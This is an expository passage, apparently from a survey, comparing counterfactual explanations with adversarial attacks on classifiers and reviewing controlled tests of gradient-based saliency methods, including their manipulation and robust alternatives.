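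For a linear score with two classes, Pawelczyk and colleagues write the penalty as max(0, −2f(x′)) and derive the step δ = cw. For the applicant, c = 0.05 gives a score of −0.45 and c = 0.1 brings her to the boundary. When c is above 0.1, the formula no longer gives the minimum. The minimum stays on the boundary because the penalty is zero beyond it and moving further only adds distance.

| | Wachter's search | Carlini–Wagner attack |
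|---|---|---|
| Penalty | squared gap between score and target | amount by which the desired class trails |
| Pull near the boundary (s = 0) | fades to nothing | stays constant |
| Reaches the boundary of a linear model | only as λ → 0 | for any large enough c |

Because its pull is constant, the attack's objective is better suited than the counterfactual search's to finding the nearest boundary point. The choice of c still matters on neural networks. In an MNIST test, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but changed the images more than necessary.

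### When the two produce the same answer

If s = 0 and c = m/‖w‖₂², then as λ goes to 0 both searches give δ = −f(x)w/‖w‖₂², which is the step DeepFool takes. Pawelczyk and colleagues present this as an equivalence between explanation and attack methods. The result is correct but unsurprising, because a flat boundary has exactly one nearest point in Euclidean distance, so any two algorithms that find it must agree.

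For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper bounds on the distance between the two altered inputs. These bounds can be very loose. For the applicant with λ = 1, s = 0 and c = 0.1, the distance between the two steps is 0.03, while the bound is 2.4. As λ shrinks towards 0, the bound grows without limit even though the steps become identical. This happens because the proof uses a general inequality that allows for differences in directions in which neither search moves. They report that no distance in their experiments exceeded its bound, but this is weak evidence that the methods behave alike.

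### Comparisons on loans, bail and income

Their direct comparisons are better evidence. They used three data sets: Adult (48,842 people), for predicting whether income exceeds $50,000; COMPAS (10,000 defendants), for deciding on bail; and German Credit (1,000 credit applications). On each they trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 ReLUs. They then ran each search on people in the test set to turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one. All the searches used Euclidean distance and could change every feature.

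To compare two changes to the same person's data, they ranked the features by how far each search moved them, then computed the correlation between the rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The table gives the average correlation between Wachter's search and each attack:

| Data | Model | With Carlini–Wagner | With DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
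| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Adult | Neural network | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| German Credit | Neural network | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The correlation between Wachter's search and an attack that works through a generative model ranged from 0.44 to 0.83, so a high correlation is not guaranteed on these data.

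The correlations for logistic regression are lower than the algebra predicts. All three formulas give a multiple of w, so the rankings should match perfectly. The difference probably comes from how the algorithms run in practice. Wachter's search used Adam, whose first step moves every feature by about the same amount, however steep its slope. A search that stops early keeps some of that distortion. The neural networks' correlations are about as high, so the curvature of these small networks seems to have made little difference.

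A rank correlation also ignores the size of a change. The applicant's steps (0.18, −0.09, 0.18) and (0.2, −0.1, 0.2) have a rank correlation of 1, but only the larger one reaches the boundary. To account for size, Pawelczyk and colleagues counted how often two searches ended at nearly the same point. On logistic regression, Wachter's search again matched DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack more closely than it matched the generative attack.

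The shared settings explain part of the agreement. Wachter's original distance divides each feature's absolute change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies between people, and adds up the results. This distance doesn't depend on the features' units, and it favours changing few features. If the loan applicant's three features vary equally, her nearest counterfactual under this distance is £4,500 more income (or savings). The correlation between that income-only change and DeepFool's three-feature step is 0.5.

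The experiment also lets the searches change age or race, which removes another practical difference between counterfactuals and attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that a search can leave fixed features unchanged by using only the slopes of the others. If the applicant can't change her savings, her step becomes £3,600 more income and £1,800 less debt, while an attacker who can falsify any entry still needs a smaller overall change. The experiment therefore shows that Wachter's search behaves like an attack when both use the same distance and can change the same features, but not that the advice a bank would give in practice resembles an attack.

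The data also had few features, and the networks were small. The theorems assume a linear score, and Pawelczyk and colleagues computed the bounds for the neural networks from local linear approximations. On large image classifiers, where one gradient step often fails to change the predicted class, two searches might end up at quite different points.

### Equally accurate models, different counterfactuals

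The answer to "what would have changed the decision?" can also depend on which of several equally accurate models a company uses. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* on images, film reviews, chest X-rays and film posters with plot summaries. Each model consists of a pretrained encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a linear classifier on top, called the head. They ran a PGD-style search on the embedding, with a fixed maximum distance and number of steps, and recorded how often the prediction changed.

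They then paired the encoders whose accuracy was most similar:

| Data | Encoders | Gap in accuracy | Gap in share of predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 point | 65 points |
| Simple shapes | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 point | 53 points |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 point | 27 points |
| Film reviews | BERT, RoBERTa | 0 points | 19 points |
| Posters and plots | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 2 points | 15 points |

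These gaps are large, but they may partly reflect differences in scale. All encoders for each data set had the same distance limit. If one encoder's embeddings are twice as long as another's, the same limit is only half as large relative to them. Scale mattered in the loan example too, where changing the unit of debt changed which applicant was nearest.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the encoder fixed. Gemou and colleagues trained several heads on the same embeddings, changing only the random starting weights. Accuracy stayed relatively stable, but the share of predictions that the search could change varied substantially. A stronger penalty on large weights (regularisation) moved the boundary further from the data and reduced the share of predictions the search could change, again with almost no effect on accuracy. A company that retrains only the last layer of its model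 could therefore give the same customer a different counterfactual, or find none within the limit.

Distance to the boundary predicted much of this variation, as it must with a linear head. The prediction improved when Gemou and colleagues added a measure of how close an embedding was to training examples of the target class. They also used that measure to sort the successful searches into "supported" changes, which end near examples of the new class, and "unsupported" ones, which cross the boundary into a region with few such examples. They regard only supported changes as good counterfactuals.

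### Telling an explanation from an attack

If the algorithms can't separate explanations from attacks, a property of the altered input might. Freiesleben's main criterion is misclassification, which only adversarial examples require. He supports this with a thought experiment about a classifier that is never wrong. One can still find a counterfactual for it, such as the nearest picture that it labels "9" instead of "3", but it has no adversarial examples because it never misclassifies anything. The two concepts therefore can't be identical.

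He also explains why the same search usually yields adversarial examples when the inputs are images. Realistic images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and training images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to be in a region the training data didn't cover, where the classifier's answer is unreliable. Such an input often still looks realistic, because completely unrealistic ones lie further from the original. Loan applications and similar data have fewer features with simpler relations between them, so a small change more often describes a plausible applicant.

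Applying the criterion requires facts about the world that neither the search nor the model can supply. Suppose the search returns an applicant with £2,000 more income, £1,000 less debt and £2,000 more savings, and the model approves her. This result is a counterfactual, but it is an adversarial example only if such a person would default, since approving her would then be wrong. The bank can't observe whether she would default, because she is hypothetical.

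Defining adversarial examples by misclassification also gives an odd result for some dishonest applicants. Suppose the model wrongly refuses someone who would repay, and she then gets the loan by inventing two pets. She has deceived the lender, but her application doesn't count as adversarial because approving her is the right decision.

Freiesleben's other criterion is that a counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different outcome, while an adversarial example does not. He argues that a more distant counterfactual may include changes that didn't affect the outcome. In his example, a rejected woman is shown an approved applicant who differs from her nearest counterfactual only in being a man. She would think that her gender had counted against her, although it had no effect. An attacker can accept such changes, and may even prefer a more distant example because it is more likely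 to fool other models too.

In practice, this criterion doesn't separate counterfactual searches from attacks. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest successful change more carefully for their attack than many explanation methods do. Even so, the distance from their rule for choosing c was within 5% of the best they could find in only 70% of cases. Under the strict definition, we could rarely be sure that a search on a neural network had found a counterfactual. Freiesleben treats distance as the less important criterion and accepts that a near miss may still be a useful explanation.

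Browne and Swift proposed a different test in *Semantics and Explanation* (2020). As Freiesleben reports their view, counterfactuals and adversarial examples are mathematically the same, and the distinction depends on whether the changed features mean anything to a person. "£5,000 more salary" is an explanation because the recipient understands salaries, but a list of slightly altered pixel values isn't, because nobody can describe it in a helpful way.

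This captures why the loan example feels like an explanation and the noisy image doesn't. But a change that everyone understands, such as "two more pets", can still be an attack. Freiesleben also points out that researchers who attack models of tabular data developed their own methods, which change features that experts consider irrelevant. They would hardly have needed these methods if every change to an understandable feature counted as an explanation instead of an attack. Individual pixels can also form something meaningful together, such as the stroke that turns a five into a six.

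Many descriptions of adversarial examples emphasise that people can't see the change, whereas explanations have to make the change obvious. But imperceptibility is hard to define precisely. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they leave the search for a good one to others. On a loan form every entry is visible, so an "imperceptible" change can only mean one that the lender doesn't check. One bank could therefore miss a false entry that another would easily notice. An honest counterfactual can also be tiny, for instance when an applicant is £50 short of the required income.

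In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by how far the search has progressed. During training they run a gradient search like Wachter's and treat a result as a "mature" explanation once the probability of the target class reaches a chosen threshold. They store unfinished points from the same searches and use them as adversarial examples to make the model more robust. This is a practical way to get two kinds of training data from one search, but it isn't a general definition, because a finished search on an image classifier can also end in meaningless noise.

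Closeness to real examples of the new class, the property that Gemou and colleagues measure, is more promising because a computer can check it without knowing the true label. Measuring it on the inputs themselves would rule out many noisy images. Gemou and colleagues measure it on embeddings, however, and they note that a change in an embedding need not correspond to a meaningful change in the input. An attack could move an image's embedding into the middle of the target class without visibly changing the picture.

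No single test separates adversarial examples from useful counterfactuals in every case. Misclassification comes closest to what researchers mean by an adversarial example, while better guides to a counterfactual's usefulness are how close it is to real data and whether the recipient can change the features it alters. An input can therefore be both an adversarial example and a useful counterfactual, or neither. For example, a counterfactual that gives an applicant an impossible age is useless as advice, but it is not an attack if the model is correct to approve that applicant.

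### Whether a meaningless change can explain a decision

Suppose a faint pattern of noise makes a network label a cat as a dog. There is a good case for calling this a truthful explanation. The statement "If the image had contained this pattern, the network would have output 'dog'" is true, and anyone can verify it by running the network on the altered image. The pattern looks meaningless to us because the network responds to things we ignore, and an accurate account of the network should include them.

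Restricting explanations to sensible changes can hide this kind of fault. Suppose two lenders' models both give our applicant a score of −0.9 and have the same slopes for income, debt and savings, but the second model also adds 0.6 for each pet. If the search may not change the number of pets, both lenders tell her to earn £2,000 more, owe £1,000 less and save £2,000 more. Only a search that may change it would show that two more pets would have been enough at the second lender. Altmeyer and colleagues similarly warn that one can generate plausible counterfactuals for a model that is also highly vulnerable to implausible ones. Jeanneret (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, likewise argues that a method for explaining a classifier has to work whatever the classifier is like.

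The opposing argument is that a true statement about an altered input may explain very little about the original decision. The noise shows that the network is sensitive near this photograph, but not which parts of the photograph led it to answer "cat", and many other patterns would also have changed the answer. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* rejects using attacks directly as explanations because people see the changes as noise, not as something they could understand or act on.

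Philosophers' accounts of counterfactuals give this objection some support. Freiesleben traces the idea to David Lewis, for whom "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true if Q holds in the possible world most similar to ours in which S holds. Similar worlds keep the laws of nature, so if no camera could produce the altered image, a statement about it describes the function inside the computer but no situation that could have arisen. According to Freiesleben, Browne and Swift object that attackers have fooled classifiers with real objects, so at least some adversarial inputs are possible.

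Altmeyer and colleagues add a stricter requirement. They call a counterfactual faithful if it agrees with what the model has learned about inputs of the target class, and plausible if it agrees with real data from that class. A counterfactual can cross the decision boundary without being either. For example, a noisy cat image that a network barely labels "dog" may be far from anything the network would treat as a typical dog, so it could misrepresent both what the network has learned about dogs and what real dogs look like.

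The disagreement is partly about what needs explaining. The noise pattern is good evidence that a small change would have altered the output, so an engineer or auditor looking for a model's weaknesses should not filter it out. But it does little to show why the network called this photograph a cat. The refused applicant's pets are a similar case. They reveal an embarrassing fact about the lender's model, which she could use to contest the decision, but they may have contributed nothing to her score of −0.9.

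## Controlled tests of what input gradients explain

People use input gradients to support two claims about a model. The first is that the output would change at a certain rate if a feature changed slightly. This is true by definition wherever the gradient exists, and anyone can check it by running the model on a slightly altered input. The second is that the model bases its decision on the features with the largest gradient magnitudes. Most people read saliency maps this way, but this claim is empirical and can be false.

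### Masking pixels and retraining

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the empirical claim on image classifiers. Their test, DiffROAR, builds on an earlier method called ROAR (remove and retrain) and works as follows:

1. Train a network, then rank the pixels of each image by the absolute slope of the predicted class's logit.
2. Make a copy of the data that keeps only the steepest k% of pixels in each image and sets the rest to zero. Make another that keeps only the least steep k%.
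3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the least steep pixels from the accuracy for the steepest.

A positive result means that the steepest pixels carry more information about the class than the least steep ones, and a random ranking scores zero on average. Retraining is needed because a network that wasn't trained on heavily masked images may fail on them whichever pixels remain. When Shah and colleagues skipped retraining, the results were inconsistent across data sets and types of network.

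They ran the test on four data sets, with k from 5% upwards:

| Data | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | fully connected | positive | positive, and larger |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | fully connected | about the same as random | positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | negative for k below 40% | positive |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten groups) | ResNet-18 | negative for k below 40% | positive |

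For the standard ResNets, a new classifier learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradient magnitudes than from those with the largest. With k at 20%, three other network designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after standard training, so the negative result did not hold for every design. Each of the three scored about 15 after adversarial training. Ranking pixels by the gradient of the loss instead of the logit gave the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10.

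DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues call this the test's main limitation, though they cite evidence that networks of the same design learn similar features. The test also can't rank features that all carry the same information. The shape of the mask may also reveal the class. If the pixels where a robust network's gradient is largest trace the outline of a monkey, a new network could recognise the monkey from the outline alone.

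### Images with a known answer

To avoid relying on retraining, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a data set in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image has two squares of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One square contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a fixed pattern of lines, the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

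Standard and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so both relied on the digit. But the standard networks had large input gradients on both the digit and the irrelevant pattern, while the adversarially trained networks had them only on the digit.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their useful features. They tested the idea by always putting the digit at the top. The standard networks' gradients then highlighted the digit and largely ignored the pattern, as the hypothesis predicts. The result also held for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits. They also found that the misleading gradients did not seem to be left over from the random starting weights, since the gradients after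 training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

A simpler example shows how leakage can arise. Suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. The score

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

classifies every such input correctly. If x₃ is 1 and the rest are zero, the decision rests entirely on x₃, yet the slopes for all five numbers are equal.

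A linear model's slopes are the same for every input, so they cannot be steep only where each input's signal is. The slopes of a network with a hidden layer could be, but Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide one can classify the data with the largest possible margin and still have equal slopes in all five places. The theorem does not show that training will find such a solution. In their experiment, a network with 10,000 hidden units had equal slopes in all five places after standard training, while an adversarially trained one had a steep slope only for the number that carried the signal.

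The equal slopes are correct, because lowering x₁ would lower the score even though x₁ is zero and contributed nothing to it. The smallest Euclidean step to the boundary lowers each of the five numbers by 0.2, so four-fifths of the total change goes to features that played no part in the original decision. The gradient is therefore a sound basis for a counterfactual but a misleading guide to which features mattered. Shah and colleagues accept that this sensitivity seems natural in hindsight, but warn that someone looking at the map could easily conclude that the irrelevant pattern had influenced the decision.

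### Adding the same function to every logit

A saliency map of a single logit has a further problem, because someone can change the map without changing any of the model's predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every logit. The softmax then multiplies the exponential of every logit by e^g(x), and this factor cancels in the division:

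e^(zᵢ + g) / Σ e^(zⱼ + g) = e^zᵢ / Σ e^zⱼ.

Every probability stays the same for every input. The gradient of each logit, however, changes by ∇g, which can be anything.

Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and a network computes a "cat" logit of 3a + b and a "dog" logit of a + 2b. In the map for "cat", the slope is 3 for a and 1 for b, so a appears to matter more. Adding 10b to both logits changes the "cat" slopes to 3 and 11, so b now appears to matter more.

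The difference between the logits is 2a − b in both versions, because

(zᵢ + g) − (zⱼ + g) = zᵢ − zⱼ.

The decision boundary, the estimated distance to it and the step that crosses it depend on this difference, so none of them changes. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss doesn't change either, because it is a weighted sum of gradients of logit differences. The shift is therefore a problem for explanations that use one logit, including the original saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues, but not for attacks or counterfactual searches that compare classes.

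Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then used Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from gradients at a late layer, to locate a football in a photograph. The map for the altered network highlighted the top-left corner instead of the ball. It highlighted the same corner for the class "maze", and again in a photograph of a dog. Maps made from the softmax probabilities were the same for the original and altered networks.

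Further training would not remove the alteration, because the added term has no effect on the loss. Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone could upload such a model to a public repository to undermine confidence in it, and that users would find the change hard to notice. Using either probabilities or a logit difference prevents this, and the gradient of a logit difference doesn't vanish when the model is confident.

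One can still distort the gradient of a logit difference or a loss, but only by changing some outputs. Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny, rapid oscillation to the loss. For instance, adding 0.001 sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10. The altered slope is accurate only over an extremely short distance, so it is useless for predicting the effect of any visible change.

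Single-logit gradients can be arbitrary, but those of ordinary networks often look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that this is because the logits also form an implicit model of what inputs in each class look like, which the gradients describe. To test this, they trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with an extra loss term that brought the implicit model closer to the data, and another with a term that pushed it further away. They then removed the pixels with the smallest gradient magnitudes and measured the remaining accuracy. The first network's gradients were more useful than the second's. They were even better than an ordinary ResNet's own gradients at identifying which pixels that ResNet could do without. However, the extra term lowered the first network's accuracy to 72.2%, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary ResNet.

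### Moving the map without changing the decision

An attacker who can't modify the model can still change a saliency map by altering the image. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for small changes that kept the predicted class while changing the map as much as possible. Their method resembles PGD, with up to 300 steps and a limit on the change to any pixel, but each step increases the difference between the original and new maps rather than the loss. It then chooses the step with the most different map from those that kept the original prediction.

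Ghorbani and colleagues altered images to change the maps that explain a classifier's predictions. They tried three goals: reducing the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, moving the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and concentrating the map on a chosen region. They tested these attacks on CIFAR-10 and on 512 correctly classified ImageNet images. The altered images looked the same to a person and received the same label, but their maps could be very different. The researchers warn that a doctor who used such a map to decide where to take a biopsy could choose the wrong place.

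Attacks on predictions cross the decision boundary, whereas attacks on maps, as *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes them, move along the boundary's contour and stay on the same side. They work because of curvature. If H is the matrix of second derivatives, the gradient after a small change δ is approximately g + Hδ. Suppose the score is

f(a, b) = 3 + 0.1a + 50ab.

At (0, 0) the slopes are 0.1 for a and 0 for b, so the map shows only a. Raising a by 0.01 increases the score by just 0.001, so the decision is as secure as before. But the slope for b becomes 0.5, five times the slope for a, which reverses their ranking.

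A ReLU network's logits have no curvature within an activation region, so they give the attack no direction in which to change the map. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth approximation, when choosing the attack's steps. The resulting images also changed the maps of the original ReLU network, where the gradient jumps as units switch on or off.

Dombrowski and colleagues reported in 2019 that maps are open to arbitrary manipulation, and, according to Shah and colleagues, traced the weakness to the geometry of neural networks. Their remedy was to smooth the explanations, for example by replacing ReLUs with softplus. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared this remedy with several others. They searched for the small change to an image that rotated its map the most,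 with a penalty for changing the network's outputs. A sensitivity of zero means the map's direction stayed fixed, and the maximum is about 2. The results for a ResNet-50 trained on a small set of photographs were:

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Softplus during training | 75% | 0.10 |
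| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Softplus substituted after training | 10% | 0.00 |

If the search didn't change the outputs, a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to rotating the map by about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The learning rate sets how far each training update moves the weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that raising it almost to the point where training becomes unstable reduces curvature with respect to the weights, and therefore with respect to the input. Their proof relies on idealised assumptions. The method needed almost no extra computation, whereas the gradient penalty made training about four times slower. The gain was smaller for a vision transformer, whose sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07. High learning rates also did not reliably stabilise maps made from a transformer's attention weights.

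A stable map can be worthless. In the last row of the table, substituting softplus after training gave perfectly stable maps but reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shah and colleagues give the example of an explanation that is identical for every input, which would be completely stable but unrelated to the model. Conversely, if the model responds differently to two nearly identical images, accurate maps of them must differ too. Manipulated maps are therefore mainly evidence that a gradient applies only very close to its input, not that someone calculated it incorrectly.

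### Explaining a large change

The gradient at an input can miss an effect that took place farther away. Take the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map would show that x has no importance, although raising x from 0 to 2 increased the output by 1. Researchers call this problem saturation.

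Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, addresses it by choosing a starting point x′, called the baseline, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from there to the input. The importance of feature i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (average slope for feature i along the line).

With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an importance of 1, which is how much the output rose. With several features, the importances add up to exactly the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice a computer averages the gradient at a limited number of points, so the sum is approximate.

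Integrated gradients also gives the right answer in the example with ten numbers. Only x₃ differs from the all-zero baseline, so it receives an importance of 1 and the other numbers receive 0. But Shah and colleagues found that the method still highlighted the irrelevant pattern in BlockMNIST images. The pattern's bright pixels differ from a black baseline, so they can receive importance.

The choice of baseline can change the result. If the baseline in the saturation example is 1 instead of 0, the importance of x is zero, because the output is the same at 1 and 2. With a black baseline, every black pixel in an image has an importance of zero, even if the classifier relies on that pixel being black. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give the same outputs for the same handwritten digits, one receiving pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1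 to 0. The raw gradients were the same for both networks, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zero produced different maps, since zero means black for one network and white for the other. With a black image as the baseline for both, the maps matched.

Integrated gradients also has the logit-shift problem when applied to a single logit. Adding g to every logit adds the integrated gradients of g to the map, so a logit difference is again the safer choice. Integrated gradients is much less vulnerable to the rapid oscillation, because the ups and downs cancel along the line. Adding 0.001 sin(10,000x) to the output would change the exact result by at most 0.002. Ghorbani and colleagues still manipulated integrated-gradients maps by altering the image.

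SmoothGrad, also from 2017, averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. It describes the average response near the input and doesn't require a baseline. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 would remove almost all of that oscillation's effect on the slope.

SmoothGrad is less useful for saturation. At x = 2 in the earlier example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves about 2.3% of the copies below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average slope is 0.023. With a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.16. Neither average reflects the full increase of 1 that x caused in the output, because SmoothGrad estimates a local slope, not the total effect of a large change. It also cannot correct feature leakage in the ten-number example, because the slopes are the same at every noisy copy. Shah and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on BlockMNIST at three noise levels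 and found that it highlighted the irrelevant pattern too.

### A path taken from a counterfactual search

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a baseline that may have nothing to do with the model or the input. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, use a gradient counterfactual search to choose both the path and the baseline:

1. Choose a reference, which is a real example from another class.
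2. Compute how the network represents the input and the reference in its second-to-last layer.
3. Move the input a short way in the direction that brings its representation closer to the reference's, recompute the gradient and repeat.
4. Use the final altered input as the baseline, and add up the original class's gradients along the path, multiplying each slope by the change in its feature.

The name refers to the two gradients in this product. One sets the path's direction, and the other measures how the original class's output responds. The search uses the same optimisation as a PGD attack but doesn't require the result to stay close to the original input. Zhuo and Ge therefore regard the final input as neither an adversarial attack nor a standard counterfactual explanation.

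They illustrate the benefit with the function max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the input (3, 3), where the output is 3. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 3), x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so integrated gradients assigns all the importance to x₁. But lowering x₁ alone to 0 reduces the output only to 2, and reaching 0 requires lowering x₂ as well. The counterfactual search ends at (0, 1), where both terms are zero, and IG² gives some importance to each feature.

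On ImageNet, IG² scored 0.805 for agreement with known relevant regions, compared with 0.536 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.482 for the raw gradient. Its advantage was smaller in a remove-and-retrain test on a synthetic benchmark, where it scored 0.377, compared with 0.356 for integrated gradients and 0.332 for a random ranking. On the same benchmark, IG² did worse than integrated gradients on infidelity.

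A map's agreement with relevant regions is only indirect evidence about a decision because, as Lerma and Lucas point out, a map can locate an object well without explaining why the network gave its answer. The IG² map also depends on the reference. When Zhuo and Ge explained a handwritten 5 by contrasting it with a 3, a 6 and a 9, the method highlighted different parts of the digit. This is reasonable for explaining why the network chose 5 over 6, but it means that no single map explains why the network answered "5". Zhuo and Ge also claim that the search ends near realistic examples of the other class, but matching a reference's internal representation does not guarantee this.

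### What one explanation reveals about a model

A gradient or counterfactual can be correct for one input and still reveal very little about the rest of the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when an explanation is informative by comparing two sets of functions. The first set contains every function that the model could be, given what we already know about it, and that gives the same prediction as the model at the input. The second contains only those functions in the first set that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set has lower Rademacher complexity than the first, where Rademacher complexity is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

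An explanation can rule out some functions and still be uninformative by this definition, because the remaining functions may be just as varied. If we know only that a model is differentiable, neither a gradient nor a counterfactual is informative. Even if we know the function's slope at one point, it could have almost any value a short distance away. Similarly, an applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough can't conclude that £46,000 would have been enough too.

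Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative when the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small, and counterfactuals when there is a limit on how fast its output can change. Consider again the applicant with a score of −0.9 and a slope of 2 for each £10,000 of income. Without a limit on curvature, she can't tell how much extra income she needs. If the lender guarantees that the slope changes by no more than 0.5 for every £10,000, her score after t units of extra income must lie between

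−0.9 + 2t − 0.25t² and −0.9 + 2t + 0.25t².

She then knows that she needs between about £4,270 and £4,790 more to reach the boundary. The lender could also supply the missing information by guaranteeing that an explanation holds throughout a region around her application.

Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single decisions are meaningless for auditing and regulation unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. They doubt that such explanations would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions.

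However, their definition is demanding because it measures knowledge of the whole function. A person contesting a decision may need only one fact, such as that the model would have approved her if her recorded race had been different.

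## Experiments that make gradient steps produce recognisable changes

Changing the pixels of a dog photograph step by step along the gradient of a standard image classifier's "cat" logit raises the logit but only makes the picture grainier. In 2019 Tsipras and colleagues reported that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks follow shapes and textures that people recognise, and that enough steps along these gradients add features of the target class to the image. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues used them to generate images with only an adversarially trained classifier.

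Since then, researchers have tried to get recognisable changes either by modifying the model so that its gradients look meaningful or by leaving the model alone and restricting the search.

### Smoothed networks

*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) tests whether aligned gradients are linked to robustness itself or only to adversarial training. It uses randomized smoothing, which makes a network robust by a different method. A smoothed network averages the original network's output over many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel. One can use the averaged probabilities to calculate a Euclidean distance within which no change to the image alters the prediction, a guarantee that adversarial training doesn't give for large networks.

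Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs, smoothed it with σ = 0.5 and ran PGD towards a chosen class. Each step followed the gradient of the target's logit, averaged over 20 noisy copies of the image. The total change was limited to a Euclidean length of 40. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about a tenth of the brightness range per value, which is plainly visible. With this budget, images made with the smoothed network or an adversarially trained one showed coherent features of the target class, while those made with a standard network did not.

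With noise of σ = 1, the search tended to produce a single instance of the target, while with σ = 0.25 it scattered features across the image. A larger σ also makes a network more robust and less accurate. When the search started from a random image with roughly the right colours for a class, the result resembled the class but was often incoherent. For example, one image meant to show a solar dish showed several overlapping dishes.

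All of this evidence is pictures judged by eye. Given this evidence, the recognisable changes are unlikely to be a quirk of adversarial training, but only one other way of making a network robust was tested. The averaged gradient is also close to what SmoothGrad computes, except that the underlying network here was trained on noisy images.

### Training for alignment

If robust networks have aligned gradients, do networks with aligned gradients become robust? Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks for alignment without showing them any altered images. For each training image and each class, they chose a direction in which the image ought to change to look more like that class. They then added a penalty to the usual loss:

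1 − cos(∇z, d),

where z is the logit for the class, d is the chosen direction and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine ignores length, so the penalty does not directly make the gradient smaller, which would have been another way to gain robustness.

Nobody knows the correct directions, so they tried several substitutes. Three of them simply point from the image towards a representative of the class, which can be one arbitrary training image, the average of all the class's images, or the nearest image in a sample from the class. The fourth comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of class y given image x satisfies

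log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x).

The middle term on the right does not depend on the image, so

∇log p(y|x) = ∇log p(x|y) − ∇log p(x).

A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, estimates both gradients on the right. (Diffusion papers call these gradients "scores", which are different from a classifier's score.) The first points towards more typical images of the class, and the second towards more typical images of any kind. Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction that makes an image more typical of this class in particular.

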